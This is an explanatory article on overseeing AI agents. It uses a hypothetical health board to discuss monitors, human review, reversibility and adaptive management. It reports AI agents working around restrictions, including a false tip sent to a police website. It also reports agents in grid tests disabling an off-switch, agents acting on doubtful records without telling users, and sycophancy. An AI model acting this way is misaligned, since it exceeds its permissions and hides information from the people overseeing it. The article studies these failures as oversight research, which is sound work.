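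| AI supervisor | Improvement when watching live (points) | Improvement after seeing the failure (points) | Interventions in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 |

Both improvement columns refer to the 62 failing runs. Even the best live supervisor rescued fewer than half of the attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol was good at explaining failures but the worst at preventing them, and it was the only model whose gap between the two was large enough to rule out chance. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the original mistake afterward.

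If people behave like the AI supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested, a board that writes excellent reports on past errors may still miss the next one. However, the study included no human supervisors, and every task had a right answer that a program could check, unlike value-laden choices.

### Finding choices that nobody mentioned

Batch review gives people more time, but there is often too much to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produced, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Reviewers may also miss that the agent made a choice. Suppose the health service's AI prepares a report on smoking and leaves out patients with incomplete records. The report may look fine, but if smokers are more likely to have gaps in their records, it will understate the problem.

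In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can bring such choices to a user's attention. They tested eight models as monitors, each on three sets of 100 software examples. In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from the instructions, and the monitor had to notice what the finished program did that the remaining instructions didn't ask for. In another, they made five changes to each program that contradicted the instructions but left it passing its existing tests. The last set used real conversations between users and agents. The monitor read each conversation until just before the user objected to something, and had to identify the choice that caused the objection.

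The monitors worked from either the raw material or a version that grouped related evidence. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other AI models graded the answers.

| What the monitor had to find | Raw material | Grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the instructions did not specify | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Behaviour that contradicted the instructions | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
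| A choice to which the user later objected | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Grouping the evidence helped most monitors, but even the best identified the users' objections only about half as well as a perfect monitor would. Longer records made the task harder. Three of the models working from raw material cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of conversations, but in only 42% of the longest third.

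The difficulty is probably greater than it appears in the real conversations, because they include only choices that a user eventually noticed. A user is unlikely to object in the same conversation to a choice that takes ten years to cause harm or that harms someone else.

### A false tip to the police

An audit can catch what earlier checks missed, but only if somebody keeps records and reviews them. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

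Anthropic was late to discover that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company disclosed this on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The actions occurred both in tests and in the company's everyday use of the model. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

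In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident in October. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users, but hundreds of millions of people were using that model. A single false form on a police website is much easier to miss. Still, anyone who saw beforehand that a test agent was about to send information to a murder inquiry would presumably have stopped it, without needing to predict what the police would do with the information. The case therefore supports a human check before an agent contacts anyone outside the organisation. Anthropic went further and suspended live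 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The workarounds also point to a weakness in approving or blocking one action at a time. If the board refuses to close one clinic, the AI might propose cutting its opening hours to almost nothing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

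Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow because overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight. A user has to pursue a goal while checking the agent's work, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Most requests are routine, so the user gets into the habit of approving them. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to maintain the user's skills. When something goes wrong, the user who has to step in is out of practice and doesn't know what the agent has been doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

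Careless oversight may also feed back into training. If an AI is trained on its overseer's approval, a tired overseer would teach it to make proposals that tired people accept.

The evidence on attention supports Mitchell and colleagues, especially the fall from 17% to 5% within a session. The evidence that skills decline is less direct, because much of it concerns other kinds of automation or tasks such as writing essays. To improve human oversight, they want developers to add pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work.

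Another reply is to let AI handle routine checks so that people can concentrate on a few important ones. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. The human testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and caught only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, so a person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing for commands like these. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

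Selective checks would save time. If the health service's AI made 300 changes a month, checking each for ten minutes would take 50 hours, while checking only the 15 most important would take two and a half. Important actions may be rare enough for this to work. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, although the sample came mostly from low-risk work.

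Fewer prompts can save time, but Yan's experiment gave no sign that they made people more discerning. In one part, an AI reviewed the 18 actions first and sent ten of them to a person, including all seven that the user had not requested. People spent about 12 seconds on each decision instead of eight, but they still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, deleting, sending and reading private information. Its members mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. The groups were small, and assignment to the third was not fully random.

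The AI may also select the wrong changes for the board to review. If it flagged half of the harmful changes and the board refused half of those, three-quarters would still go through. An AI reviewer does best with actions that almost everyone would reject, such as deleting a company's live database. Moving money from clinics to surgery breaks no rule and looks like ordinary business. The reviewer would have to flag it for the board as a choice about values, and the AgentMonBench results suggest that current monitors often miss such choices. The board can reduce this risk by listing in advance some subjects that always require a vote, if it knows which ones matter.

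Relaxing checks as an agent proves reliable has a similar problem, because an agent's record can look clean when reviewers miss its errors. Suppose the board reviews 300 changes and finds no errors. If it would have caught every error, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. If it catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, that limit rises to 3/(300 × 0.136), or about 7%. Both figures assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate.

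The board could estimate how often it catches errors by occasionally slipping a harmless fake into the list, such as an order for a million bandages, and seeing whether anyone objects. It should do this before it gives the AI more freedom. But the result would apply only to errors that people can recognise on sight, not to effects that appear slowly, such as those of closing a clinic.

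## Keeping actions reversible

If the health board approves a harmful change, it can limit the damage by undoing the change. This is the main reason to prefer reversible actions when nobody can foresee their effects. But the board first has to know which actions it can reverse.

### What it takes to undo an action

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects at an acceptable cost within the time available. The board therefore needs to know what it could restore, what that would cost, who would have to do it and how soon. The answers may differ for different parts of the same decision. For example, the board can restore a clinic's budget by itself but may need a landlord's agreement to reopen the building.

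*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state after an AI agent changes it. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes, shown here with examples from the health service.

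| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Reading the waiting list |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved version | Act, then tell someone | Editing a private draft of the budget |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an agreed allowance | Booking an overtime shift that has a cancellation fee |
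| Hard to recover | Other people, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Dismissing a clinic's nurses |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act alone | Sending patients' records to the wrong company |

Even simple undoing can erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

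### Restoring a service is harder than restoring a file

The third condition, that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change, almost never holds for a change in public policy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world, which are only partly reversible. Patients and nurses are part of that world, and a patient who found the clinic locked will remember it even after the board reverses its decision.

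Trust is slow to restore. If the clinic reopens after a year, patients may stay away because they expect it to close again, and family doctors may have stopped referring people to it. The board can pay for the same rooms and opening hours and still have a much less useful service.

A profession can be harder still to rebuild, because experienced staff train new ones. Suppose the region hires no stop-smoking advisers for six years. The local training course closes for lack of students, and the best advisers retire. The board could then restore all the posts and find nobody qualified to fill them.

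People also come to rely on the new arrangement. Two years after the March decision, surgeons will have moved to the region for weekend work and patients will have booked operations. Moving the money back would harm them, much as restoring the old file erased someone else's paragraph, so the board would have to treat the reversal as a new decision.

An action can therefore be technically reversible even when its social effects are not. If the AI mistakenly announces on the service's website that a clinic has closed, it can remove the page in seconds, but that won't help a smoker who has already read the page, cancelled an appointment and given up trying to quit.

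### What an open option is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be worth giving something up to keep an option open. They studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. If building is permanent and people will later learn more about what the area is worth, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify building now, because the builder also gives up the chance to use the later information. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and losing it is a loss even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

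Suppose the board can sell its clinic buildings and dismiss the staff for good. There is a 0.6 chance that smokers will do just as well with help from pharmacies, in which case the sale gains 100 units of benefit. There is a 0.4 chance that they won't, in which case the sale loses 120. The expected value of selling now is:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

The board could instead wait, at a cost of 10. If waiting reveals the truth, the board sells only in the good case:

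0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Waiting is much better, even though selling now has a positive expected value. The benefit comes entirely from avoiding the bad sale, which has an expected loss of 48.

But the truth may not emerge. Suppose waiting reveals it with probability p, and that the board sells anyway if it learns nothing. The value of waiting is then:

60p + 12(1 − p) − 10 = 2 + 48p

This is more than 12 only if p is greater than 10/48, or about 0.21. A board that waits and learns nothing ends up with 2, less than it would have made by selling at once. Keeping the option open is valuable only if useful information is reasonably likely to arrive in time.

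Delay matters for the same reason. If waiting costs 10 a year and is certain to reveal the truth eventually, it is worthwhile only when the answer comes within 4.8 years. Lung disease takes about ten years to appear, so the board would have to rely on a surrogate measure.

The board may also learn nothing by waiting about what would happen without the clinics, because they are still open. To find out, it has to close some of them. Suppose it closes a tenth of the clinics, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and delays closing the rest, which reduces the plan's value by 9. If the board learns the truth from the trial, the plan is worth 1.2 + 54 − 9, or about 46. This is nearly as good as learning the truth without closing anything, but the district in the trial bears a permanent loss if the sale was a mistake.

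### Penalising an AI for closing off options

AI researchers have tried to make reversibility something a program can calculate, mostly out of concern about side effects. An AI rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and its designers can't list everything it shouldn't break.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach:

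penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → y) − R(now → y), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states y. In the simplest version, R(x → y) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. The baseline is the state the researchers compare with the present one. The AI's total reward is its task reward minus β times the penalty, and the designers choose β. A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty for an irreversible act, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

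A simple health service might have four possible states, with clinics open or closed and weekend surgery on or off. If the board can reach all four at first and then permanently closes the clinics, the reachability of the two states with open clinics drops from 1 to 0. The penalty is the average drop across the four states, (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Cancelling weekend surgery carries no penalty if the board can restart it.

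A simpler rule would penalise the AI whenever it could not return to the baseline. But an AI that had broken one vase would then have no reason to protect the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the AI had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box in either direction made the exact baseline unreachable, so the simple rule gave the AI no reason to avoid pushing it into a corner, where it would stay stuck. With relative reachability, the AI took a slightly longer route and pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved.

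The choice of baseline also matters. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the AI interfered with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. When they used the state that would have resulted if the AI had never acted, some versions of the AI rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems. To catch delayed harm, the researchers also had to simulate what would happen after each action.

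In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured the loss of options differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it does not have to pursue, and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an AI that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal.

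The full method avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five of Turner and colleagues' grid tests, while an ordinary learner failed three. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough. This suggests that an AI could protect people's ability to change their minds without first learning what they want, which is encouraging for value-laden choices. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random goal in a much larger simulated world, where the AI completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

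The 2019 method handled delayed effects poorly. Its simplest version looked only one step ahead and still disabled the off-switch, because most of the consequences came later. The version that passed simulated up to nine steps, which was enough in a test where the switch had to be disabled within two. But to include the effect on lung disease, the board's AI would have to simulate about 120 monthly packages, and so make the ten-year forecast that the board had hoped to avoid.

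Relative reachability also requires comparing every possible state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond small grids. They suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to the states people care about. Someone would then have to decide which states matter most, so the measure would no longer be free of value judgments.

### Learning what cannot be undone

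An AI can also estimate reversibility from experience. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility as the probability of returning to the state before it, under whichever later way of acting makes that most likely. They estimate this by training a model to guess which of two observations came first. A change is probably irreversible if the observations always come in the same order, as with a whole vase and a broken one, and probably reversible if both orders are about equally common, as with an open door and a closed one.

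They used these estimates to penalise or block actions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can ruin a level by pushing a box against the wrong wall, an AI with the penalty learned faster and solved all 1,000 test levels. In a pole-balancing task, blocking the less reversible moves let an AI that otherwise moved at random outperform two standard trained AIs, which lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

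In a third environment, the AI had to cross a garden without stepping on the grass. With blocking, it learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, though it learned more slowly. The model that did the blocking had learned from earlier runs in which an AI moved at random. Spoiling grass does no harm in a simulation, but a health service that used this method to learn which closures were permanent would first have to make some permanent closures.

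The order of events can also make a reversible action look irreversible. If no board has ever tried to reopen a closed clinic, the records will always show "open" before "closed", even if reopening would be easy. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using AIs whose behaviour varies, but such variation is harder to arrange in a hospital. The blocking threshold is also hard to set, because a strict one can stop the AI from learning its task and a loose one lets irreversible actions through.

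*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using one threshold everywhere and for comparing only events that are close together in time, which hides actions that take a long time to reverse. The paper replaces the trained model with a running estimate of how often the AI gets back to earlier states, and adds a step that returns the AI to one of them. This helps when a program can go back to an earlier state, but the estimate is little use for an action the AI has never taken.

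### Reversibility checks for language-model agents

More recent work applies the idea to agents that make bookings, change records and send messages. In a chat, the user can usually read a mistake and ignore it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that once the AI has tools, the same mistake can cause a change that can't be undone, and that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction.

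In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks an agent's action before it happens. People first write down how each tool's effects could be undone. The program then looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if the sequence scores below 0.80.

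The check improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of customer-service work. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores do not directly measure how much harm the check prevented, so some of the lost performance may have been worth it. Still, a strict rule against irreversible actions can reduce task performance, since customers often ask for things that are hard to undo.

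An agent that recognised such actions by itself would need fewer blanket rules. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in *AgentAbstain*. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second is the same task with one change, such as conflicting instructions or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

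The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% of cases where the task was only to provide information. This is indirect evidence about whether they recognise irreversible actions, because some changes can be undone. Some individual cases give more direct evidence. For example, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

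Newer models are more careful in at least one situation. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible requests, such as cancelling a flight for Sophia Silva. The search displayed one matching booking but reported that there were two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never carried out the request. But when the search returned only the first record, with no sign of another, these three acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Their caution depended on a warning sign, which may be absent when the harm is slow, as with lung disease.

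Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing the action. Agents that had previously held back then acted more often. This would be reasonable if they told the user about the doubt while there was still time to object. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted despite the reported second match told the user in at most half of those cases. An undo tool can therefore make oversight worse, because the agent takes more risks and the user doesn't know there is a reason to undo the action.

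### Is reversibility easier to predict than harm?

When the board calls an action reversible, it is predicting that a remedy will work, that someone will have the authority and money to apply it, and that nobody will have suffered permanent harm in the meantime. Grinsztajn and colleagues make the prediction explicit by defining reversibility as the probability of returning to the earlier state.

People and programs get this prediction wrong even for software. Waghmare and Sufi's draft classes for 481 tools differed from the classes implied by the tools' standard safety labels in 118 cases. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious. The reviewer mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches, so it is unclear from the comparison which ratings were right. Some disagreements came from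 different assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on its context, so the action's name is not always enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

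Still, people can often test this kind of prediction before they rely on it. An engineer can check today that a backup restores correctly, without knowing whether next month's software update will be harmful. The board could close one clinic for a month and see whether its nurses and patients return when it reopens. It would learn something about reopening clinics long before it learned anything about lung disease, and could use the result for later decisions.

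Reversibility helps most with files and least with institutions. The board can learn little from closing the service for a month about what would happen after six years, when the advisers have retired. It needs less foresight if it can rely on a tested plan for restoring the service instead of a forecast of disease, but it still has to predict how long that plan will work and which people the restored service would reach too late to help.

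### When doing nothing is irreversible

Another objection is that waiting can also do permanent damage, so a rule that favours reversible actions is misleading if it treats delay as harmless. While the board studies the March proposal, some patients on the surgical waiting list may lose the ability to walk. If the AI recommends a new screening programme and the board delays it for a year, some cancers will become untreatable.

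Some impact measures compare each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, even when it would cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash, so it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which the crash would have wrecked anyway. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but acknowledge that this is hard to define for tasks in general. For a health service, the baseline might be last year's budget, the care that patients were promised or whatever would prevent the most deaths, and the choice depends partly on values.

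The board can account for harmful delay more easily in the option-value calculation, by including permanent harm in the expected loss from waiting. If that raises the loss from 10 to 30, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth is above 30/48, or about 0.63. If the loss is above 48, waiting is not worthwhile even if the board is certain to learn the truth. The board then has to compare two irreversible losses, and a general preference for reversible actions cannot tell it which to accept.

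Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that cancels a flight and then stops to ask about rebooking may leave the traveller with no seat, so it should check the new flight before cancelling the old one. Similarly, the board could set up help in pharmacies before it closes the clinics, so that it can stop at any point without leaving smokers without help.

### What developers tell their models

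Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists reversibility among the factors Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help with something potentially harmful, along with the severity of the harm and the number of people it would affect. In questions about power, Claude should also consider whether the harm could become almost permanently entrenched.

The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude works on a long task on its own. It suggests that Claude keep working while finding a way to ask its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It also asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, since that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, which partly answers the objection about inaction.

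This approach is more flexible than a fixed rule such as POLAR's, and probably better suited to cases where delay also does harm. But it depends on the model identifying destructive actions, and some of these, such as closing a clinic, can look like ordinary business.

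## Revising the policy as evidence comes in

A health board can reopen a clinic only if it notices that the closure was a mistake and then acts. It may do neither, since it can always find a reason to wait for another quarter's figures. Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s to deal with this problem. The people in charge treat a policy as an experiment. They write down what they expect, measure what happens and change the policy if they were wrong. Institutions have tried this for about 50 years, so there is a long record of how often they actually change their policies.

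### How adaptive management works

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters worked out the method for managing fisheries and other natural resources. As Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, explain, data on ecosystems are sparse and managing an ecosystem also changes it, so surprises are inevitable. They wanted managers to design their actions as probes that would yield knowledge as well as food or timber. The cycle has six stages:

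1. Managers agree on an objective and list the actions they could take.
2. Scientists write down rival models of how the system works and give each a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one.
3. The scientists use each model to predict the result of an action before anyone takes it.
4. Managers choose an action, partly for its expected benefit and partly for what it will teach them.
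5. They monitor the result, and the scientists raise the weights of the models that predicted it well.
6. Managers choose the next action using the new weights.

The scientists use Bayes' theorem to update the weights. They multiply each weight by the probability of the observed result under its model, then scale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

A small policy change may be safe but provide almost no evidence about which model of its effects is right. Suppose the health board has two models of what will happen if it closes one district's stop-smoking clinics. In the first, 100 fewer people will quit over the next year, while in the second, pharmacies will take over and the number will stay the same. The board gives each model a weight of 50%, and the district's figures vary randomly with a standard deviation of 40. If the board closes the clinics and the number falls by 80, that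 result is 6.5 times as probable under the first model, whose weight rises to 87%. If the board instead cuts opening hours by a tenth, the first model might predict a fall of 10, and a fall of 8 would raise its weight from 50% to just 50.5%.

Managers who choose the larger change because it is more informative are practicing active adaptive management. In the passive form, they choose whatever looks best under the current weights and learn only what that choice reveals. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, point out that the active form is not always better, since an experiment can harm part of the system and managers may not learn enough from it to justify running it.

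A small trial can also mislead. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes a proposal to reduce salmon fishing across the whole Fraser River in Canada to see whether the stocks would recover. Government biologists preferred to test the idea at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and a colleague objected that this would miss the most important effect, because salmon might return to abandoned sites only after numbers had risen throughout the river. Similarly, if smokers can travel to the next district, the health board may find that closing one district's clinics looks harmless only because the neighbouring clinics are still open.

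### One cycle with ducks

The United States has used adaptive management to set its duck-hunting seasons since 1995. Johnson's *Adaptive Harvest Management* explains how officials chose the rules for 2001. They disagreed about whether ducks killed by hunters add to natural deaths or mostly replace them, because fewer of the remaining ducks then die of other causes. They also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Combining the two possible answers to each question gave four models of the mallard population in the middle of the continent.

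| Model | Weight in 1995 | 1996 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting adds to deaths, strong crowding effect | 25% | 65.5% | 91.2% | 97.5% |
| Hunting adds to deaths, weak crowding effect | 25% | 34.5% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Hunting replaces deaths, strong crowding effect | 25% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Hunting replaces deaths, weak crowding effect | 25% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

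Between the spring counts of 2000 and 2001, the population fell from 10.5 million to 8.7 million. Before the second count, the odds in favour of a strong crowding effect were about 10.4 to 1. The new weights imply that the count was 3.7 times as probable under that model as under its closest rival, which raised the odds to about 38 to 1.

The new weights made the hunting rules slightly more generous. Officials set out the rules in a grid that gave the best type of season for each combination of mallards and prairie ponds, which ducks need for breeding. With 6 million mallards, the grid prescribed a restrictive season in the three western regions if there were 2.5 million ponds, but a liberal one if there were 5.5 million. The actual figures, 8.7 million mallards and 2.7 million ponds, led to a liberal season. In the Mississippi region, this meant 60 days of hunting and up to six ducks a day.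 Officials expected hunters to take about 13% of adult males.

This cycle is unusually complete, but some of what was learned was probably wrong. The scientists became suspicious because the weights had moved so quickly. All four models shared an equation that overestimated the next year's population by about 25%. The winning model predicted the fewest ducks when numbers were high, so an error that inflated every prediction would have favoured it. In 2002, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service corrected for the bias and began to allow for all sources of prediction error. By 2024, the Service had replaced the four models with a single one whose uncertain quantities it updates each year.

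Officials have also moved a trigger. In 2003, state representatives asked the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service not to close the season completely unless mallard numbers fell below 5.5 million. According to the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), officials had to rescale this limit in 2008, when they stopped counting Alaskan birds. Their first calculation gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed this would lead to 70% more closed seasons in two regions. They chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected number of closures about the same. This was a reasonable technical correction, and they published the calculation, but it also shows how easily a group can adjust a trigger when it dislikes the result.

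Because the programme is passive, it provides little information about actions that officials rarely choose. HuntingLife reports that the 2026 survey found 5.9 million mallards, the fewest in more than 30 years. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, still expects liberal seasons for 2027–28, because current data suggest that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than hunting does. That may well be right, but a long run of liberal seasons provides little direct evidence of how a restrictive season would affect duck numbers.

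### How often institutions complete the cycle

Few other programmes have got this far. Over 20 years, Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls and replication. A decade later, Walters (2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* and found that most had never produced an experimental programme.

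Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature up to 2011 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology and related fields. Only 61 claimed to put it into practice, and these described 54 projects. The team found quantitative results for 27 projects, and only 13 had compared the results of management with an underlying model. Agencies may have completed other projects without publishing them, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. However, most of the 13 had lasted ten years or less. A health board that ran its programme for a similar time might end it just as the first figures on lung disease arrived.

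The most common explanation is that institutions do not pay for monitoring. The 2007 review by Walters also blamed a lack of people willing to do the hard work of running a new programme, and decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty. A legal duty doesn't solve this. Walters notes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine protected areas. Many groups helped choose the areas, but few showed interest in the monitoring that would show whether they worked.

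Many programmes also have no agreed trigger for revising the policy. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine describe a typical restoration project that is called adaptive although nobody has written down rival hypotheses or decided what will change if the results are disappointing. Years later, the project has produced data, but nobody has learned anything from it. Even in the duck programme, whose 2001 report Johnson principally wrote, managers took years to recognise that hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt than about the programme's original aim, the largest sustainable harvest.

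People with a stake in the current policy can block a revision. Walters found that researchers and managers often treated experiments as a threat to their existing programmes. Johnson and Pine think this behaviour is usually rational, because an official who changes course appears to admit a mistake. They want agencies to reward evidence-based revisions and keep a record of every prediction, result and change.

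Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, counted the obstacles reported in 65 papers on wildlife management. Of those with empirical support, 73% arose within the adaptive process itself, 14% came from laws and institutions, and 13% came from the ecosystem. The barnacle goose is an example of a legal obstacle. European countries protected it when it was rare, and in three or four decades it became the continent's most abundant goose. That protection now prevents managers from setting a goal to reduce its numbers, even though people are allowed to hunt much rarer species.

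An AI could build rival models for the health board in an afternoon. This would save the board work, but the programmes that Walters studied seldom stopped for lack of models. In seven of the 25 cases, the participants kept investing in data and more detailed models and never ran the experiment. A board with a very capable AI might be even more tempted to do the same.

### Setting the triggers in advance

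Planners who deal with rising seas have a method that requires them to agree in advance on what will trigger a change of policy. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, start from the idea that every policy eventually stops meeting its objectives as conditions change, at what they call an adaptation tipping point. Planners draw a map, like a metro map, of the policies they could switch to at each tipping point. They then choose the first actions, keep the long-term options open and decide which signals should prompt a switch.

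The signal has to come early enough for the next policy to take effect. Suppose 150 people a month quit smoking in the region, and the board never wants the number to fall below 80. The figures arrive three months late, and hiring more advisers takes 12 months, so the board needs 15 months' warning. If the number is falling by two a month, the calculation is:

trigger = 80 + 2 × 15 = 110

If the number falls by six a month, the trigger would have to be 170, which is above the starting level. The board would have to begin hiring before the decline started, which would require a forecast. In this example, a trigger based on observed results works only if the decline is slower than about 4.7 people a month. The board therefore needs a good idea of how fast things could get worse and how long its own response will take, but it doesn't need to know what smoking will look like in ten years.

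The method has spread widely. Maven's Notebook's *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (2024) reports that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed up to 300 papers and 230 case studies. But a plan with triggers does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of ten years of practice in New Zealand, notes that people rarely act before the effects of climate change arrive, even when they have information about the likely effects.

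### Similar ideas in AI governance

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it once imagined human-level AI arriving in a single moment, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It releases each one both to learn how to make the next one safe and to give society time to adapt. This approach worked quickly for the GPT-4o update that flattered users, where the harm was easy to see.

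Releasing a product and watching what happens is closer to Lindblom's small steps than to adaptive management, which also requires making rival predictions and deciding what result would change the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds some of this by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one requires. The thresholds cover severe risks such as biological weapons, but they don't specify, for example, how much dependence on chatbots would be too much.

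Holden Karnofsky explained the general form of such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model gains a specified capability, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay development or release if they are missing. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure users can't easily get that help.

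An if-then commitment takes effect when a model shows a specified capability in a test, so it gives earlier warning than a trigger based on harm. But somebody must foresee which capabilities will cause harm and how to test for them. That is feasible for weapons but much harder when an AI allocates a health budget, because no particular capability separates an AI that makes good trade-offs between surgery and prevention from one that makes bad ones.

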